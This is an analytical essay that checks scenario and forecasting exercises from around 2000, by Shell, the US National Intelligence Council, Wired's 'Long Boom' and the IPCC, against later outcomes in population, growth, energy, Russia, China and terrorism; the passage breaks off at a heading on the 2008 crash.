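# How well scenario exercises from around 2000 anticipated what happened

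## What the scenario exercises were and how they were made

Scenario planning is the practice of writing several different accounts of how the future could unfold, so that decision-makers can consider more than one possibility. Military planners began it after the Second World War, and companies and governments later took it up. Around the year 2000, a number of organisations published scenarios of the world in 2010, 2015 or 2020. They included the oil company Shell; the US National Intelligence Council, a small office that does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies; the Global Business Network, a Californian consulting firm; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Those years have passed, so readers can now compare the scenarios with what happened. The comparison is also useful because writers on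 artificial intelligence now use scenarios to describe where that technology may lead.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a story of how the future could unfold, usually told without a probability. A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or will happen with a given probability, by a given date. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) made a forecast when it put world population in 2015 at 7.2 billion, a figure that statisticians can check.

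In a public booklet, *Global Scenarios 1998-2020* (1999), Shell's planners called scenarios "plausible and challenging stories, not forecasts". In a diagram from a later set of Shell slides, a forecaster draws one line from the present to one future, while a scenario writer starts from managers' existing picture of reality and follows several paths to several futures. Shell still says on its website that its scenarios are "absolutely not predictions or expectations of what will happen", and that all of them are likely to be wrong in one way or another. The IPCC similarly defined scenarios as "alternative images of how the future might unfold".

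In practice, the distinction between scenarios and forecasts is less clear. In his lecture *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century*, Ged Davis (2002), who led Shell's scenario team, argued that some elements of the future are "predetermined": when monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, an observer can forecast the flood in Calcutta days ahead. The scenario writer's job is to separate such elements from the real uncertainties. So a scenario offered as merely possible will usually contain forecasts, in the parts its writers thought too certain to vary.

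A scenario set is a group of scenarios, usually two to four, that authors publish together for readers to weigh against each other. Its horizon is the last year the scenarios cover. A driver is a force, such as population growth or new technology, that the authors treat as shaping the future. Trend extrapolation means projecting the future by continuing a past rate of change. A discontinuity is a sudden break from trend, such as a war, a financial crash or a pandemic. A shared assumption is anything the authors take as true in every scenario of a set. For example, the National Intelligence Council wrote four scenarios for 2015, and the world gains about a billion people in all of them. The scenarios differ on whether economic growth is strong enough to absorb them.

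How far ahead a scenario looks matters less to practitioners than an outsider might expect. Davis told the same audience that scenarios should inform strategy for the next one to three years. On that view, a scenario about 2020 could serve its purpose by 2003 even if it was quite wrong about 2020.

### From RAND to the Global Business Network

The US Air Force created the first scenarios after the Second World War to anticipate surprise nuclear attacks, according to the company history *40 Years of Shell Scenarios* (2013). Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, the research institute that served the Air Force, later rewrote them for business. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) lists the French government, along with RAND and the US military, as users in the 1950s. Shell's Pierre Wack acknowledged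 the French practice of *la prospective* as one of his influences.

Shell turned to scenarios because of doubts about forecasting. In the 1960s its planners used a computer model, the Unified Planning Machinery, to produce five-year forecasts of steady expansion. The oil industry began to question such forecasts in 1967, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), a history drawn from Wack's papers at Oxford. Wack and a colleague, Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn was leading at the Hudson Institute, which looked ahead to 2000 to test the idea of "growth forever". The exercise produced essentially two worlds: a "standard" one of free trade and harmony, and a "world of internal contradictions" with protectionism and heavy government direction. Shell adopted both and renamed the standard world the Belle Epoque.

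Davis dates the first real use of scenarios at Shell to 1972, when Wack's team drew up six of them. One included a sharp rise in the oil price, which came in 1973, and the method's reputation dates from then. Andersson treats much of that reputation as later myth-making, and proposes that Shell used the scenarios to persuade its own managers, Western governments and the public that a large oil company still had a useful future at a time when oil producers and environmentalists were both talking about limits. That is a reason to check whether scenarios left out futures their sponsor might prefer not to advertise, although the unpleasant world Shell described in 1967 was one in which the oil majors declined and died.

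Peter Schwartz, whom Andersson calls Wack's disciple, took the method from Shell to the Global Business Network, which he founded in 1987 with several partners, including Napier Collyns, another former Shell planner. The firm trained and advised the managers of large multinationals. Davis linked Shell to climate science as well. He was facilitator and lead author of the IPCC's emissions scenarios from 1997 to 2000, and is listed as Gerald Davis among the authors of the *Summary for Policymakers* by Nakićenović, Davidson and colleagues. The exercises of these years were therefore not independent, and where a Shell set and an IPCC set agree, some of the agreement may come from shared authors and habits.

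### The sets and their readers

Eight publications make up the record. The National Intelligence Council produced three, starting with *Global Trends 2010* (1997), which circulated narrowly in February 1997 and was released to the public that November. Shell also produced three: global scenarios in 1998, a pair of energy scenarios in 2001, and a new set of global scenarios, summarized for the public in *People and Connections* (2002). "The Long Boom" appeared in the technology magazine *Wired* on 1 July 1997 (Dunn, 2022, *The end of the Long Boom*). Schwartz and Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine, wrote it. The eighth publication is the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000).

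| Publication | Author | Date | Horizon | Scenarios | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2010* | National Intelligence Council | 1997 | 2010 | None: one "most likely" outlook | US national security policymakers |
| *Global Trends 2015* | National Intelligence Council | December 2000 | 2015 | Four, in an appendix to one main outlook | US national security policymakers |
| *Global Trends 2020* | National Intelligence Council | December 2004 | 2020 | Four | US national security policymakers |
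| *Global Scenarios 1998-2020* | Shell | 1998; public booklet 1999 | 2020 | Two | Shell managers; summary for the public |
| Energy scenarios | Shell | 2001 | 2050 | Two | Shell managers; summary for the public |
| *People and Connections* | Shell | 2002 | 2020 | Two | Shell managers; summary for the public |
| "The Long Boom" | Schwartz and Leyden | July 1997 | 2020 | One, with a list of dangers | Readers of *Wired* |
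| *Emissions Scenarios* | IPCC | 2000 | 2100 | 40, in four families | Climate researchers and governments |

The intended readers shaped the content of the exercises. The National Intelligence Council aims its series at policymakers "early in each administration", according to the foreword to the seventh edition, and *Global Trends 2015* came out five weeks before George W. Bush took office. Shell wrote its scenarios primarily for its own use. In the internal version, Shell (1998) told staff that earlier sets had dealt with global issues such as the oil price, whereas this one would concentrate on strategic questions facing the company. The public booklet is a short overview of that work. ClimateFiles has since posted the longer documents, including a separate volume on regions and quantification, in *1998 Shell Internal TINA Group Scenarios 1998-2020 Report*, so anyone checking the scenarios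 need not rely on the booklet alone.

### Four ways of building a scenario set

**Workshops and extrapolation.** For *Global Trends 2010*, the first edition, the intelligence council held conferences with the Institute for National Strategic Studies in autumn 1996 and invited academics, journalists and business people. Council staff then wrote up what they believed to be the "most likely consequences" of global trends. The participants discussed alternative scenarios, but the report contains no set of them. It also doesn't try to forecast surprises, because the council considered genuine discontinuities rare. The council wrote in *Global Trends 2025* (2008) that the first edition had relied primarily on expertise inside the intelligence agencies, so outsiders may have had less influence than the guest list suggests.

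The National Intelligence Council took a different approach the next time, bringing several dozen specialists to two unclassified workshops in September and October 1999. They listed the drivers of change to 2015 at the first workshop, then combined them in different ways at the second to make four scenarios, adding uncertainties and unlikely "wild card" events. A year of conferences followed, on subjects from migration to the arms industry, and outside experts criticised a draft in October 2000. For population and natural resources, the council's staff mostly extrapolated existing trends and claimed fairly high confidence. For technology, economic growth, governance and conflict, they distilled expert opinion. The council described these judgments as more speculative because so much depended on decisions that societies and governments had yet to make.

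*Global Trends 2015* mostly presents a single outlook, based on the combination of drivers judged most likely. One page near the end lists eight possible discontinuities in about a sentence each, and an appendix contains the four scenarios from the 1999 workshops. Assessing only the scenarios would therefore leave out the main body of the report.

**Contrasting stories about one dominant force.** Shell's team began with its own managers. According to Davis, the planners first found out what people in the company took for granted, then identified the drivers that could upset those beliefs and agreed on which elements would persist over the period. From the remaining uncertainties, they chose those that would most help with present decisions and wrote a story around each direction these might take. They added numbers after writing the stories. Managers then tried their strategies against each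 story in workshops, more than fifty of which were held for the 1992 set.

In that set, Shell treated globalisation, liberalisation and new technology as one great force and asked whether people would embrace it (*New Frontiers*) or resist it (*Barricades*). Three years later the team decided that resistance was a story for "only a very small part of the world" and dropped it. The force was by then nicknamed TINA, for "There Is No Alternative", and in the 1995 scenarios the team asked only which kind of society would exploit it best. By 1998, according to Shell's public account, the question was whether institutions and rules would channel the change from above or newly rich and educated individuals would drive it from below. The method produces scenarios that differ sharply on whatever question the team chooses, but not on the force itself, which by 1998 they all assumed by design.

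**One preferred future with a list of dangers.** Schwartz had run scenario work at Shell, but "The Long Boom" does not follow Shell's method. Schwartz and Leyden picked one destination, a prosperous and open world, and wrote the history that would lead to it. Practitioners call scenarios that start from a vision "normative", and Davis lists the type among the four standard ones. They put everything that could go wrong into a list of ten short "spoilers", such as a halt to European integration. After screenshots of the list spread online, Snopes confirmed in *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* that it is genuine. Spoilers take little work to write, though, because each one only names a danger. A full alternative scenario also has to explain what would set the danger off, how it would combine with others and what the world would look like afterwards.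 The council's page of discontinuities has the same weakness as the spoilers.

Two years later Schwartz and Leyden expanded the essay into a book with a third author, Joel Hyatt. In it they envisioned sustainable growth of between 4% and 6% a year. The reviewer for Knowledge at Wharton quoted that figure with approval in *mapping out the next 20 year boom*.

According to the IPCC, its teams began with the published literature on emissions and then wrote four storylines, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. These were written descriptions of how population, economies and technology might develop over the century. Six modelling teams then turned the storylines into numbers. The IPCC lists groups at Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies, ICF Consulting in the United States and the Dutch public health and environment institute among the six. More than one team ran each storyline, so the spread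 of results within each storyline reflects differences between models as well as between assumptions about the world.

The project produced 40 scenarios. The drafters first sorted them into seven groups, but delegates at the approval meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000 merged two of these, according to the IPCC. Three of the six remaining groups belong to the A1 family and differ in their energy technology: one relies heavily on fossil fuels, one mostly avoids them and one is balanced. The project posted one "marker" scenario for each family on its website during the open review. Later users often took the markers for central estimates, but a marker need not be the median or mean of its family, according to the glossary of the IPCC's Working Group III.

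The IPCC declared all 40 scenarios "equally valid" and gave none a probability. The modellers assumed no new policies to carry out the UN climate convention or meet the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets, although the IPCC acknowledged that governments affect emissions through many other policies. They also deliberately left out the disaster scenarios they had found in the literature. The IPCC's scenarios are the easiest of all to check, because they consist of figures for population, income, energy and emissions rather than accounts of particular events such as a war or crash.

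### The mood of 1997 to 2001

Most of these authors were writing in good times, at least as seen from the United States. American share prices, especially those of technology companies, rose until March 2000. Governments had set up the World Trade Organization in 1995, and China was negotiating to join. The Soviet Union had broken up less than a decade earlier, and no other state came close to matching American military power.

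The texts reflect the optimism of the period. The council's *Global Trends 2010* wrote of "the triumph of the West" and thought national economic policy was "fast becoming an oxymoron". Three years later the council treated the role of the United States as a separate driver, and expected the world economy to return to the growth rates of the 1960s. Shell found TINA "more powerful than ever". Dunn calls the central idea of "The Long Boom" a "smug neoliberal fantasy" and notes that similar arguments abounded. The New Statesman article gives as an example the columnist Thomas Friedman's theory of December 1996 that no two countries that both had a McDonald's had ever fought a war against each other. Some contemporaries thought the optimism was overdone. A Publishers Weekly reviewer likened the tone of the book *The Long Boom* to that of *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 bestseller which held that American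 shares were far too cheap.

The Asian financial crisis began while the scenarios were being written. Thailand let its currency fall on 2 July 1997, the day after the *Wired* essay appeared, and the crisis spread through East Asia and then to Russia. The National Intelligence Council reissued its 2010 study that November with a note that its judgments still stood. By 2000 the council conceded that it had not foreseen the crisis, and added that its projections for East Asia "remain fairly optimistic". Shell blamed weak domestic institutions in the affected countries and saw no threat to globalisation.

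The council still expected extremism and violence in regions where people felt left behind, and its outlook for sub-Saharan Africa was bleaker in 2000 than in 1997. But it mostly treated such troubles as exceptions to a favourable overall picture, and Shell's view remained favourable after the technology boom ended. In July 2002, ten months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with technology shares far below their peak, Davis was still telling an audience in Glasgow that globalisation, liberalisation and advancing technology "will determine the future". Only *Global Trends 2020*, which the council finished at the end of 2004, was written entirely after the attacks and the invasion of Iraq.

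## How to check a scenario set against what happened

Many scenario writers would reject such a check, arguing that a scenario can't be wrong if it wasn't a prediction. Shell has told readers for decades that its scenarios are not predictions, and Shell (2026) repeated the warning in January, adding that they are not accounts of what will "probably happen" either.

Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, defended this position most fully. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) accepted that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, and thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so managers learn to trust their forecasts in calm years and then find them useless when the world changes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but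 it shrank by 1.8%. Wack concluded that hiring better forecasters would not help, because past behaviour never implies a single "right" projection.

Wack's other argument was about the purpose of scenarios. Shell's planners had at first wanted scenarios that they "would not be ashamed of" when they later compared them with reality. Then they found that most managers read the scenarios with interest and carried on as before. Wack dropped the original aim and tried to change the picture of the world on which managers based their decisions. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of him in the *Journal of Management Development*, quotes him as saying that good scenarios "are not a group of quasi-forecasts, one of which may be right". On this view, a scenario works if it helps managers make better decisions, and it hardly matters whether events follow the story.

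### What a scenario set can get wrong

Scenario writers do make forecasts, which weakens this defence. Wack recalled that by 1973 his team knew oil prices would rise sharply, and was unsure only of the date, the size of the rise and how governments and companies would react. This was a good forecast, and Shell's reputation for foresight rests largely on it. Anyone who cites the oil shock in favour of the method is already comparing scenarios with events, and should be willing to count the other cases too.

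Shell still makes such claims. In *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), it writes that plausible scenarios "indicate a near-term overshoot" of the 1.5°C goal for global warming. A reader who sees several scenarios that all pass 1.5°C will reasonably expect warming to pass it.

A check should also consider the scenarios' stated purpose. Shell describes its current scenarios as designed to "stretch management" into considering even remote possibilities. In the 2002 booklet, Shell said that its scenarios "help us to anticipate significant changes". According to the profile, Wack proposed judging scenarios by what they leave out and whether they lead to action. Under the first test, managers should not be able to look back and find that the scenarios had missed important events. Applying that test requires comparing the scenarios with what happened.

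A scenario set fails by its authors' own standard if the main changes of the period appear in none of its scenarios. A single scenario need not come true, and most can't, because the scenarios in a set contradict one another. RAND researchers found some evidence of such failure when they reviewed 52 evaluations of scenario work for the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009). One of those evaluations, an addendum to the 1999 report of a US commission on national security, covered 20 scenario studies and found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns. Comparisons of scenarios with later events seem to be rare. The RAND researchers sorted the 52 works into five groups, including typologies and studies of how organisations use scenarios, but had no group for such comparisons.

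Part of Wack's argument still holds. A scenario set could omit a financial crash and still help its readers react to one more quickly. Comparing the set with events shows only what the scenarios contained, so assessing their effect on readers' judgement requires other evidence.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, has attempted a similar check. Its grants depend on forecasts of ten years or more, so it wanted to know how far to rely on them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes how its reviewer searched for studies of past forecasts, found a few with serious flaws, and commissioned a new study with a target of at least 400 forecasts. The main conclusion was that, for seven reasons, it is difficult to learn much of value from these studies.

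Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others expected a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

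Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are. Getting half of one's forecasts right is a fine record for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%. There is also usually no baseline to compare the results with. A forecaster can be right every time by predicting only easy things, such as a world population above 5 billion in ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in a large study of political experts by fixing the possible answers in advance. He might ask whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay the same as a share of its budget, so a random guess had one chance in three of being right. But by the time he published in 2005, few of the study's ten-year forecasts had come due.

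Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate if nobody planned to check, and Open Philanthropy's reviewer found that the people who ran or paid for even the best-known exercises had apparently never checked them. Without a controlled experiment, it is hard to tell why one method did better than another. It is also unclear whether old forecasts resemble the ones a reader cares about today.

All of these apply to scenario sets, and the last two apply especially strongly because the exercises from around 2000 were few and shared authors. Open Philanthropy's evidence is only indirectly about scenarios, because the reviewer who chose sources for the commissioned study required authors who had tried to say which events were more likely and excluded those who merely wanted to "paint possible futures".

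The review includes old forecasts that anyone can check, such as one from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3% too high. It is harder to draw general conclusions from many such results. A check of a few named documents has a more modest aim, and can deal with several of the seven problems if the checker works in the right order.

### The procedure

A check should start from the original text and its date, because later accounts can get details wrong. A library catalogue, for example, lists Shell's 2002 booklet as "global scenarios to 2010", although the booklet looks out to 2020. A bigger danger is that people remember the successful scenario and forget the other scenarios in the set. Wack's six scenarios of 1972 fell into two families. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, two years later than in reality, and in the other there was enough energy,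 one way or another. Shell deserves credit for the first family, but it is not quite accurate to say that Shell predicted the 1973 oil crisis. The checker should also copy out all the claims before looking up any outcomes. Someone who has the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind will notice every sentence about terrorism in a report from 2000 and give those sentences more weight than they had in the report.

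The claims then need sorting into three kinds: flat claims, which say without qualification that something will happen; conditional claims, which depend on something else; and scenario content, which belongs to one story in a set. In *Global Trends 2015*, the National Intelligence Council expected the populations of Japan, Italy and Spain to decline "in the absence of dramatic increases in birthrates or immigration". Spain then had one of the largest waves of immigration in Europe, and gained about six million people by 2015. The condition didn't hold, so the claim about Spain is neither right nor wrong. Japan had no such wave and was shrinking by 2015, so the council was right about Japan. Something unexpected always happens in fifteen years, which makes it easy to excuse a wrong forecast by adding a condition afterwards. A condition should therefore count only if it appears in the original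 text and a reader can check whether it held.

Authors sometimes include a scenario because they don't believe it, so a scenario that matches what happened doesn't always show foresight. In one of Shell's 1972 scenarios, oil stayed plentiful. The planners called it "three miracles" because it required three very unlikely things to happen at once, and they used it to show managers how implausible the managers' own expectations were. If oil had stayed plentiful, Shell could hardly have claimed to have foreseen it.

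The checker marks each flat claim, and each conditional claim whose condition came about, as right, wrong or too vague, after deciding how large an error is acceptable. Vague claims must stay in the count, since leaving them out would reward vagueness. The council wrote that some African countries with high rates of AIDS would see "reduced population growth or even declining populations", which is true if growth slows anywhere, even if no population falls. Claims can also be too easy to get right. The council correctly stated that people in most countries would live longer, but an error there would have been surprising.

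The next step after checking individual claims is to check coverage, which is whether at least one scenario in the set contained what later happened. The usual mistake is counting a match too easily. A set with one prosperous world and one miserable world will seem to cover almost anything, because one of them will always match the mood of the time. A stricter checker looks for a scenario that contained the particular development and some account of how it came about, so that a reader could have prepared for it.

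The shared assumptions are harder to spot, because authors rarely argue for something they all take for granted. In Wack's account, Shell's first four scenarios, from 1971, differed on economic growth and on the role of coal and nuclear power, but all four had oil-producing governments raising their share of revenue when a price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975. Producers acted two years earlier. A list of shared assumptions should also include the ones that held, because a list of failures alone would make any scenario set look like a poor guide to what happened.

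The last step is to compare the scenarios' numbers with forecasts from two simple rules that anyone could have used at the time: trend extrapolation and the no-change forecast, which keeps a quantity at its present value. This shows whether the expert work added anything. The comparison is fair only if the rules use figures that were available when the scenarios were written. A checker who knows the outcome can also easily cheat by choosing the past period that gives the best or worst trend, so the checker should try more than one period where the choice matters.

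### The population page of *Global Trends 2015*

Population is a good subject for this check because the council gave exact figures, which can be compared with later counts. It should also be the subject the council forecast most accurately. Demographers know roughly how many adults there will be in fifteen years because most of them have already been born.

The United Nations publishes the standard population estimates, and the current edition is *World Population Prospects 2024*. According to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), that edition gives a world population of 8.23 billion for 2025. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, quoted in Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026), says the population has grown by 800 million since 2015, which implies about 7.4 billion in that year. South Africa had about 56 million people in 2015, Russia about 145 million, and Pakistan somewhere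 between 210 and 220 million. Round figures are safer than exact ones because demographers revise their estimates for past years whenever a new census comes in.

The council's own figures for 2000 are enough for the no-change forecast. An analyst could also have worked out the trends in December 2000. The council put world population growth at 1.3% a year. South Africa's census of October 1996 found 40.6 million people, which implies growth of about 1.8% a year between then and the council's figure for 2000. Pakistan's population had grown by about 2.7% a year between its censuses of 1981 and 1998. Russia's had been shrinking by about 0.3% a year in the late 1990s but shrank by about 0.5% in 1999, so its trend is given as a range.

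The error is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. For South Africa, that is (38.7 − 56) / 56, or −31%. A negative error means the forecast was too low.

| | Council's figure for 2000 | Council's forecast for 2015 | Outcome in 2015 | Council's error | No-change error | Trend error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6.1 billion | 7.2 billion | 7.4 billion | −3% | −18% | 0% |
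| South Africa | 43.4 million | 38.7 million | 56 million | −31% | −23% | +1% |
| Russia | 146 million | 130–135 million | 145 million | −7% to −10% | +1% | −4% to −7% |
| Pakistan | 140 million | about 195 million | 210–220 million | −7% to −11% | −33% to −36% | −1% to −5% |

The council did much better than the no-change forecast for the world and for Pakistan, and worse for South Africa and Russia. Trend extrapolation did at least as well as the council in all four rows, although for Russia the steeper trend only matches the top of the council's range. The council described its method for population as "informed extrapolation of existing trends", but in these four cases the information it added did not make its forecasts more accurate than simple extrapolation.

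The world figure is still a good forecast. The council expected annual growth to slow from 1.3% to about 1% by 2015. If growth fell evenly between those rates, the population would rise from 6.1 billion to 7.24 billion, which matches the council's 7.2 billion. Growth slowed later than the council expected. It was still about 1.2% in 2015, and Statistics Times gives 0.83% for 2026. The 3% error in the total understates the miss, because most of the people alive in 2015 were already alive in 2000. The council expected a gain of 1.1 billion and the world gained about 1.3 billion, so the forecast missed roughly a sixth of the increase.

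The council expected Pakistan's population to grow by 39% over fifteen years, slower than in the past, and actual growth was close to that. Its forecast was too low because it started from 140 million people in 2000, when Pakistan probably had about 155 million. The trend rule started from the same low number and came closer only because its growth rate was too high. The trend rule's near-perfect score for South Africa is partly luck of the same kind, since later estimates put that country's population at 45 to 47 million in 2000 and its growth slowed afterwards.

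Such an adjustment does not correct the council's forecast for South Africa. The council expected the population to fall by 4.7 million, mainly because of AIDS, but it rose by roughly ten million. Combination drug treatment had existed since 1996, but it cost more than $10,000 a year per patient and few people thought poor countries could afford it. In February 2001, two months after the council published its forecast, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year. South Africa's government resisted providing the drugs for several years, then began a public treatment programme in 2004. By 2015 more than three million South Africans were taking them, and life expectancy, which had fallen to the low fifties, was back above sixty.

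Treatment can't be the whole explanation. The forecast was about 17 million people too low, and only about seven million South Africans were living with HIV in 2015. Even if all of them had died, more than half of the gap would remain. Some of the gap comes from the low starting figure and some from immigration, especially from Zimbabwe. The rest must come from more births or fewer deaths than the council projected.

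A condition in the council's chapter on Africa does not excuse its South African figure. The council wrote there that AIDS would devastate the adult population "in the absence of a major medical breakthrough", but it attached no condition to the figure itself. The medicine also already existed, and only its price and governments' willingness to pay for it changed. A more interesting defence is that a warning can prevent what it warns of. President Bush started a large American programme of AIDS treatment abroad in 2003, and alarming projections were part of the case for it. Nobody can say how much the council's projection contributed, and a forecast that assumed no response was still a poor guide to the population of 2015.

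Russia's population forecast is harder to mark because of its wording. The council wrote that the population "may drop" to "as low as" 130 to 135 million, and elsewhere attributed the same figures to Russian experts, who thought it "could fall" that far. Neither statement is strictly false, but the council gave no other figure, and it also stated flatly that the populations of the region's Slavic countries would continue to decline. Russia's population declined until about 2009, when it reached roughly 143 million, and then began to grow. Death rates fell after 2005, as did deaths from alcohol, and life expectancy rose from about 65 years to 71. Births recovered from their very low 1990s level, and migrants arrived from Central Asia and other former Soviet republics. The no-change forecast came within 1%, but only because a fall and a partial recovery happened to cancel out.

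The council's other population claims had mixed results. It expected India to have "more than 1.2 billion" people, up from 900 million. India had about 1.3 billion in 2015, so the claim was right, but it was less bold than it looked because India had already passed one billion in 2000. The council was also right that more than nine-tenths of world population growth would be in developing countries, as had been the case for years. It expected North America, Australia and New Zealand to grow faster than other developed countries, at 0.7% to 1% a year. The United States grew at about that rate, but Australia averaged about 1.4%.

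The council did worst on cities. It expected 40% to 50% of South Asians to live in towns by 2015, but only about a third did. Its map of the largest cities shows Lagos growing from 12.2 million people in 2000 to 24.4 million in 2015, about twice what the UN later estimated. A fair check would leave out Tokyo, because most of the gap between the projected 28.7 million and the UN's later estimate of about 37 million comes from where statisticians draw the city's boundary.

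## The US intelligence council's Global Trends reports

Population should have been the easiest subject to forecast in *Global Trends 2015*. Most of the report deals with economic growth, energy, war and the prospects of particular countries. The National Intelligence Council was less sure about these subjects but still made mostly unqualified predictions, usually using "will". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous World of 2015* described the outlook as generally positive, with some hedging.

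### Twelve claims about 2015

The table marks twelve of the main claims. World growth is the yearly average at market exchange rates.

| Council's claim for 2015 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| World growth back at the level of the 1960s and early 1970s, about 5% a year | About 3% a year from 2001 to 2015 | Wrong, or void if the council's "brakes" count as conditions |
| Energy demand up nearly 50% | Up 36% to 40% | Too high |
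| Oil demand above 100 million barrels a day | About 95 million | Too high |
| Natural gas use more than doubled | Up about 45% | Wrong |
| Nuclear energy use at its 2000 level | Almost unchanged | Right |
| No substantial rise in real energy prices | Oil above $100 a barrel for most of 2011 to mid-2014 | Wrong |
| US global influence "unparalleled" | Largest military budget and main reserve currency | Right |
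| Russia internally weak, with its UN Security Council seat as its main link to the world | Recovery until 2008, war in Georgia, annexation of Crimea | Mostly wrong |
| China a stronger economy and regional military power | Yes, and sooner than expected | Right |
| Terrorists attack US facilities, companies and citizens abroad | Yes, but the worst attack was in the United States | Right but incomplete |
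| Adversaries attack the United States through computer networks | Yes | Right |
| North Korea, and probably Iran, able to threaten the United States with long-range missiles | North Korea first tested such a missile in 2017; Iran had tested none by 2015 | Wrong, narrowly for North Korea |

Five of the twelve forecasts were right or nearly right. Four of those contain no numbers, and the fifth, on nuclear energy, was a forecast of no change.

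The growth claim matters most, because the council's hopes for stability depended on it. A forecast that repeated the 1990s average, a little under 3% a year, would have been almost exactly right. Economists can also weight each country by what its money buys at home, which makes China and India count for more. By that measure, world growth averaged just under 4% from 2001 to 2015. It ran above 5% from 2004 to 2007, so the council looked right for those four years, until the financial crisis.

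The council's regional forecasts were less accurate. It expected Western Europe to narrow its performance gap with the United States, and Japan to do better than in the 1990s. Instead, Europe fell further behind and Japan grew even more slowly. The council also expected most African states to miss out on growth, but sub-Saharan Africa grew by around 5% a year until 2014.

Extending the growth in energy use of the 1990s would have given a rise of about 23%, and extending the growth since 1985 would have given about 30%. The council's forecast had a larger error than one of these extrapolations and a smaller error than the other. It came that close partly because the council overestimated both economic growth and improvements in efficiency, and the two mistakes offset each other. The council also expected gas use to grow faster than use of any other energy source, but coal use grew faster than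 gas use, mostly in China.

China's growth also explains several of the other misses. The council expected that growth but did not work out how it would affect the countries that sold to China. It reported that many experts thought China could keep growing at 7% a year or more. At 7%, the economy would have become 2.8 times larger in fifteen years, but it grew by nearly 10% a year and became four times larger. Chinese demand for oil, coal and metals helped push up world prices, which the council had expected to stay low. Expensive oil then paid for Russia's recovery, and expensive minerals helped many African countries whose commodities the council had expected to keep losing value.

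The council judged that Russia would lack the resources to impose its will even on its former Soviet neighbours. But Russia's economy grew by about two-thirds between 2000 and 2008, and Russia fought Georgia in 2008, took Crimea in 2014 and sent aircraft to Syria in 2015. The council anticipated Russian politics much better than Russian power. It expected a drift towards authoritarian rule, and cited President Putin's "own bent toward hierarchical rule from Moscow" when he had been in office for less than a year. It also expected Ukraine to remain vulnerable to Russian pressure over energy, and Ukrainians of all parties to prefer independence to reintegration.

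The council correctly anticipated China's rise and some of the military detail. It expected China to have "tens to several tens" of nuclear missiles aimed at the United States, and in 2015 the Pentagon counted 50 to 60 Chinese intercontinental missiles. But the council wrote that the influence of communism and authoritarianism was weakening, and that Beijing's ability to control information would probably be "sharply reduced". The Communist Party instead built the world's most elaborate system of internet censorship and tightened its control after Xi Jinping took over in 2012.

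The Korean forecast is hard to score because the council covered both outcomes. It said that unification would absorb South Korea's energies for ten to fifteen years, and that without unification the North's weapons would "continue to cloud regional stability". The second outcome occurred, with North Korea testing a nuclear device in 2006 and two more by 2015. The council also thought the North could have several long-range Taepo Dong-2 missiles in service by 2005. Pavgi pointed out in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* that the North had tested the missile but still not deployed it almost a decade later.

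The passage on computer attacks holds up well. The council expected states and smaller groups to use them because they are anonymous and fall short of open war. It admitted it did not know whether they would ever become "a decisive combat arm". By 2015 hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government. The council thought much less about attacks by the United States. Most investigators attribute the best-known cyber operation of the period, the Stuxnet program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, to the United States and Israel.

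### Terrorism before September 2001

Critics have argued most about the terrorism passages. The Washington Times (2012) wrote that the council had mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. The council did not mention al-Qaeda, but it did discuss attacks on American soil. It expected "asymmetric" attacks, meaning those that avoid a direct fight with a stronger military, to become the main kind of threat to "the US homeland". It wrote that some terrorists would try to use chemical or biological weapons against the United States itself, and that Afghanistan would probably remain a haven for terrorist groups. In a passage that Pavgi quotes, it also described a shift from state-sponsored groups to loose transnational networks that used information technology.

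Still, the paragraph headed "Terrorism" is mainly about attacks on military and diplomatic facilities abroad, and lists companies and citizens as other likely targets. A reader who relied on the whole report would have prepared more for missile and biological attacks than for hijacked airliners. The Hart-Rudman commission on national security had been blunter, warning in 1999 that Americans would probably die in attacks on American soil.

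The CIA later gathered the report's passages on terrorism on its website in *"Global Trends 2015" Terrorism-Related Excerpts*, under the heading "CIA & The War on Terrorism". In the original, those passages are scattered among dozens of pages on trade, ageing, water and missile defence, so someone who reads only the excerpts could wrongly think terrorism was a main theme.

The council's bigger failure was not anticipating the American response. It expected major states to minimise their direct involvement in other countries' internal conflicts, and wrote of a shrinking permanent US military presence abroad. Within 27 months of publication the United States had invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. The council had considered whether Iraq might build a nuclear weapon or test an intercontinental missile before 2015, but not whether the United States might go to war over that possibility. It named the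 role of the United States as one of its seven drivers, but wrote mostly about what others might do to the country or because of it.

### The brakes on growth and the crash of 2008

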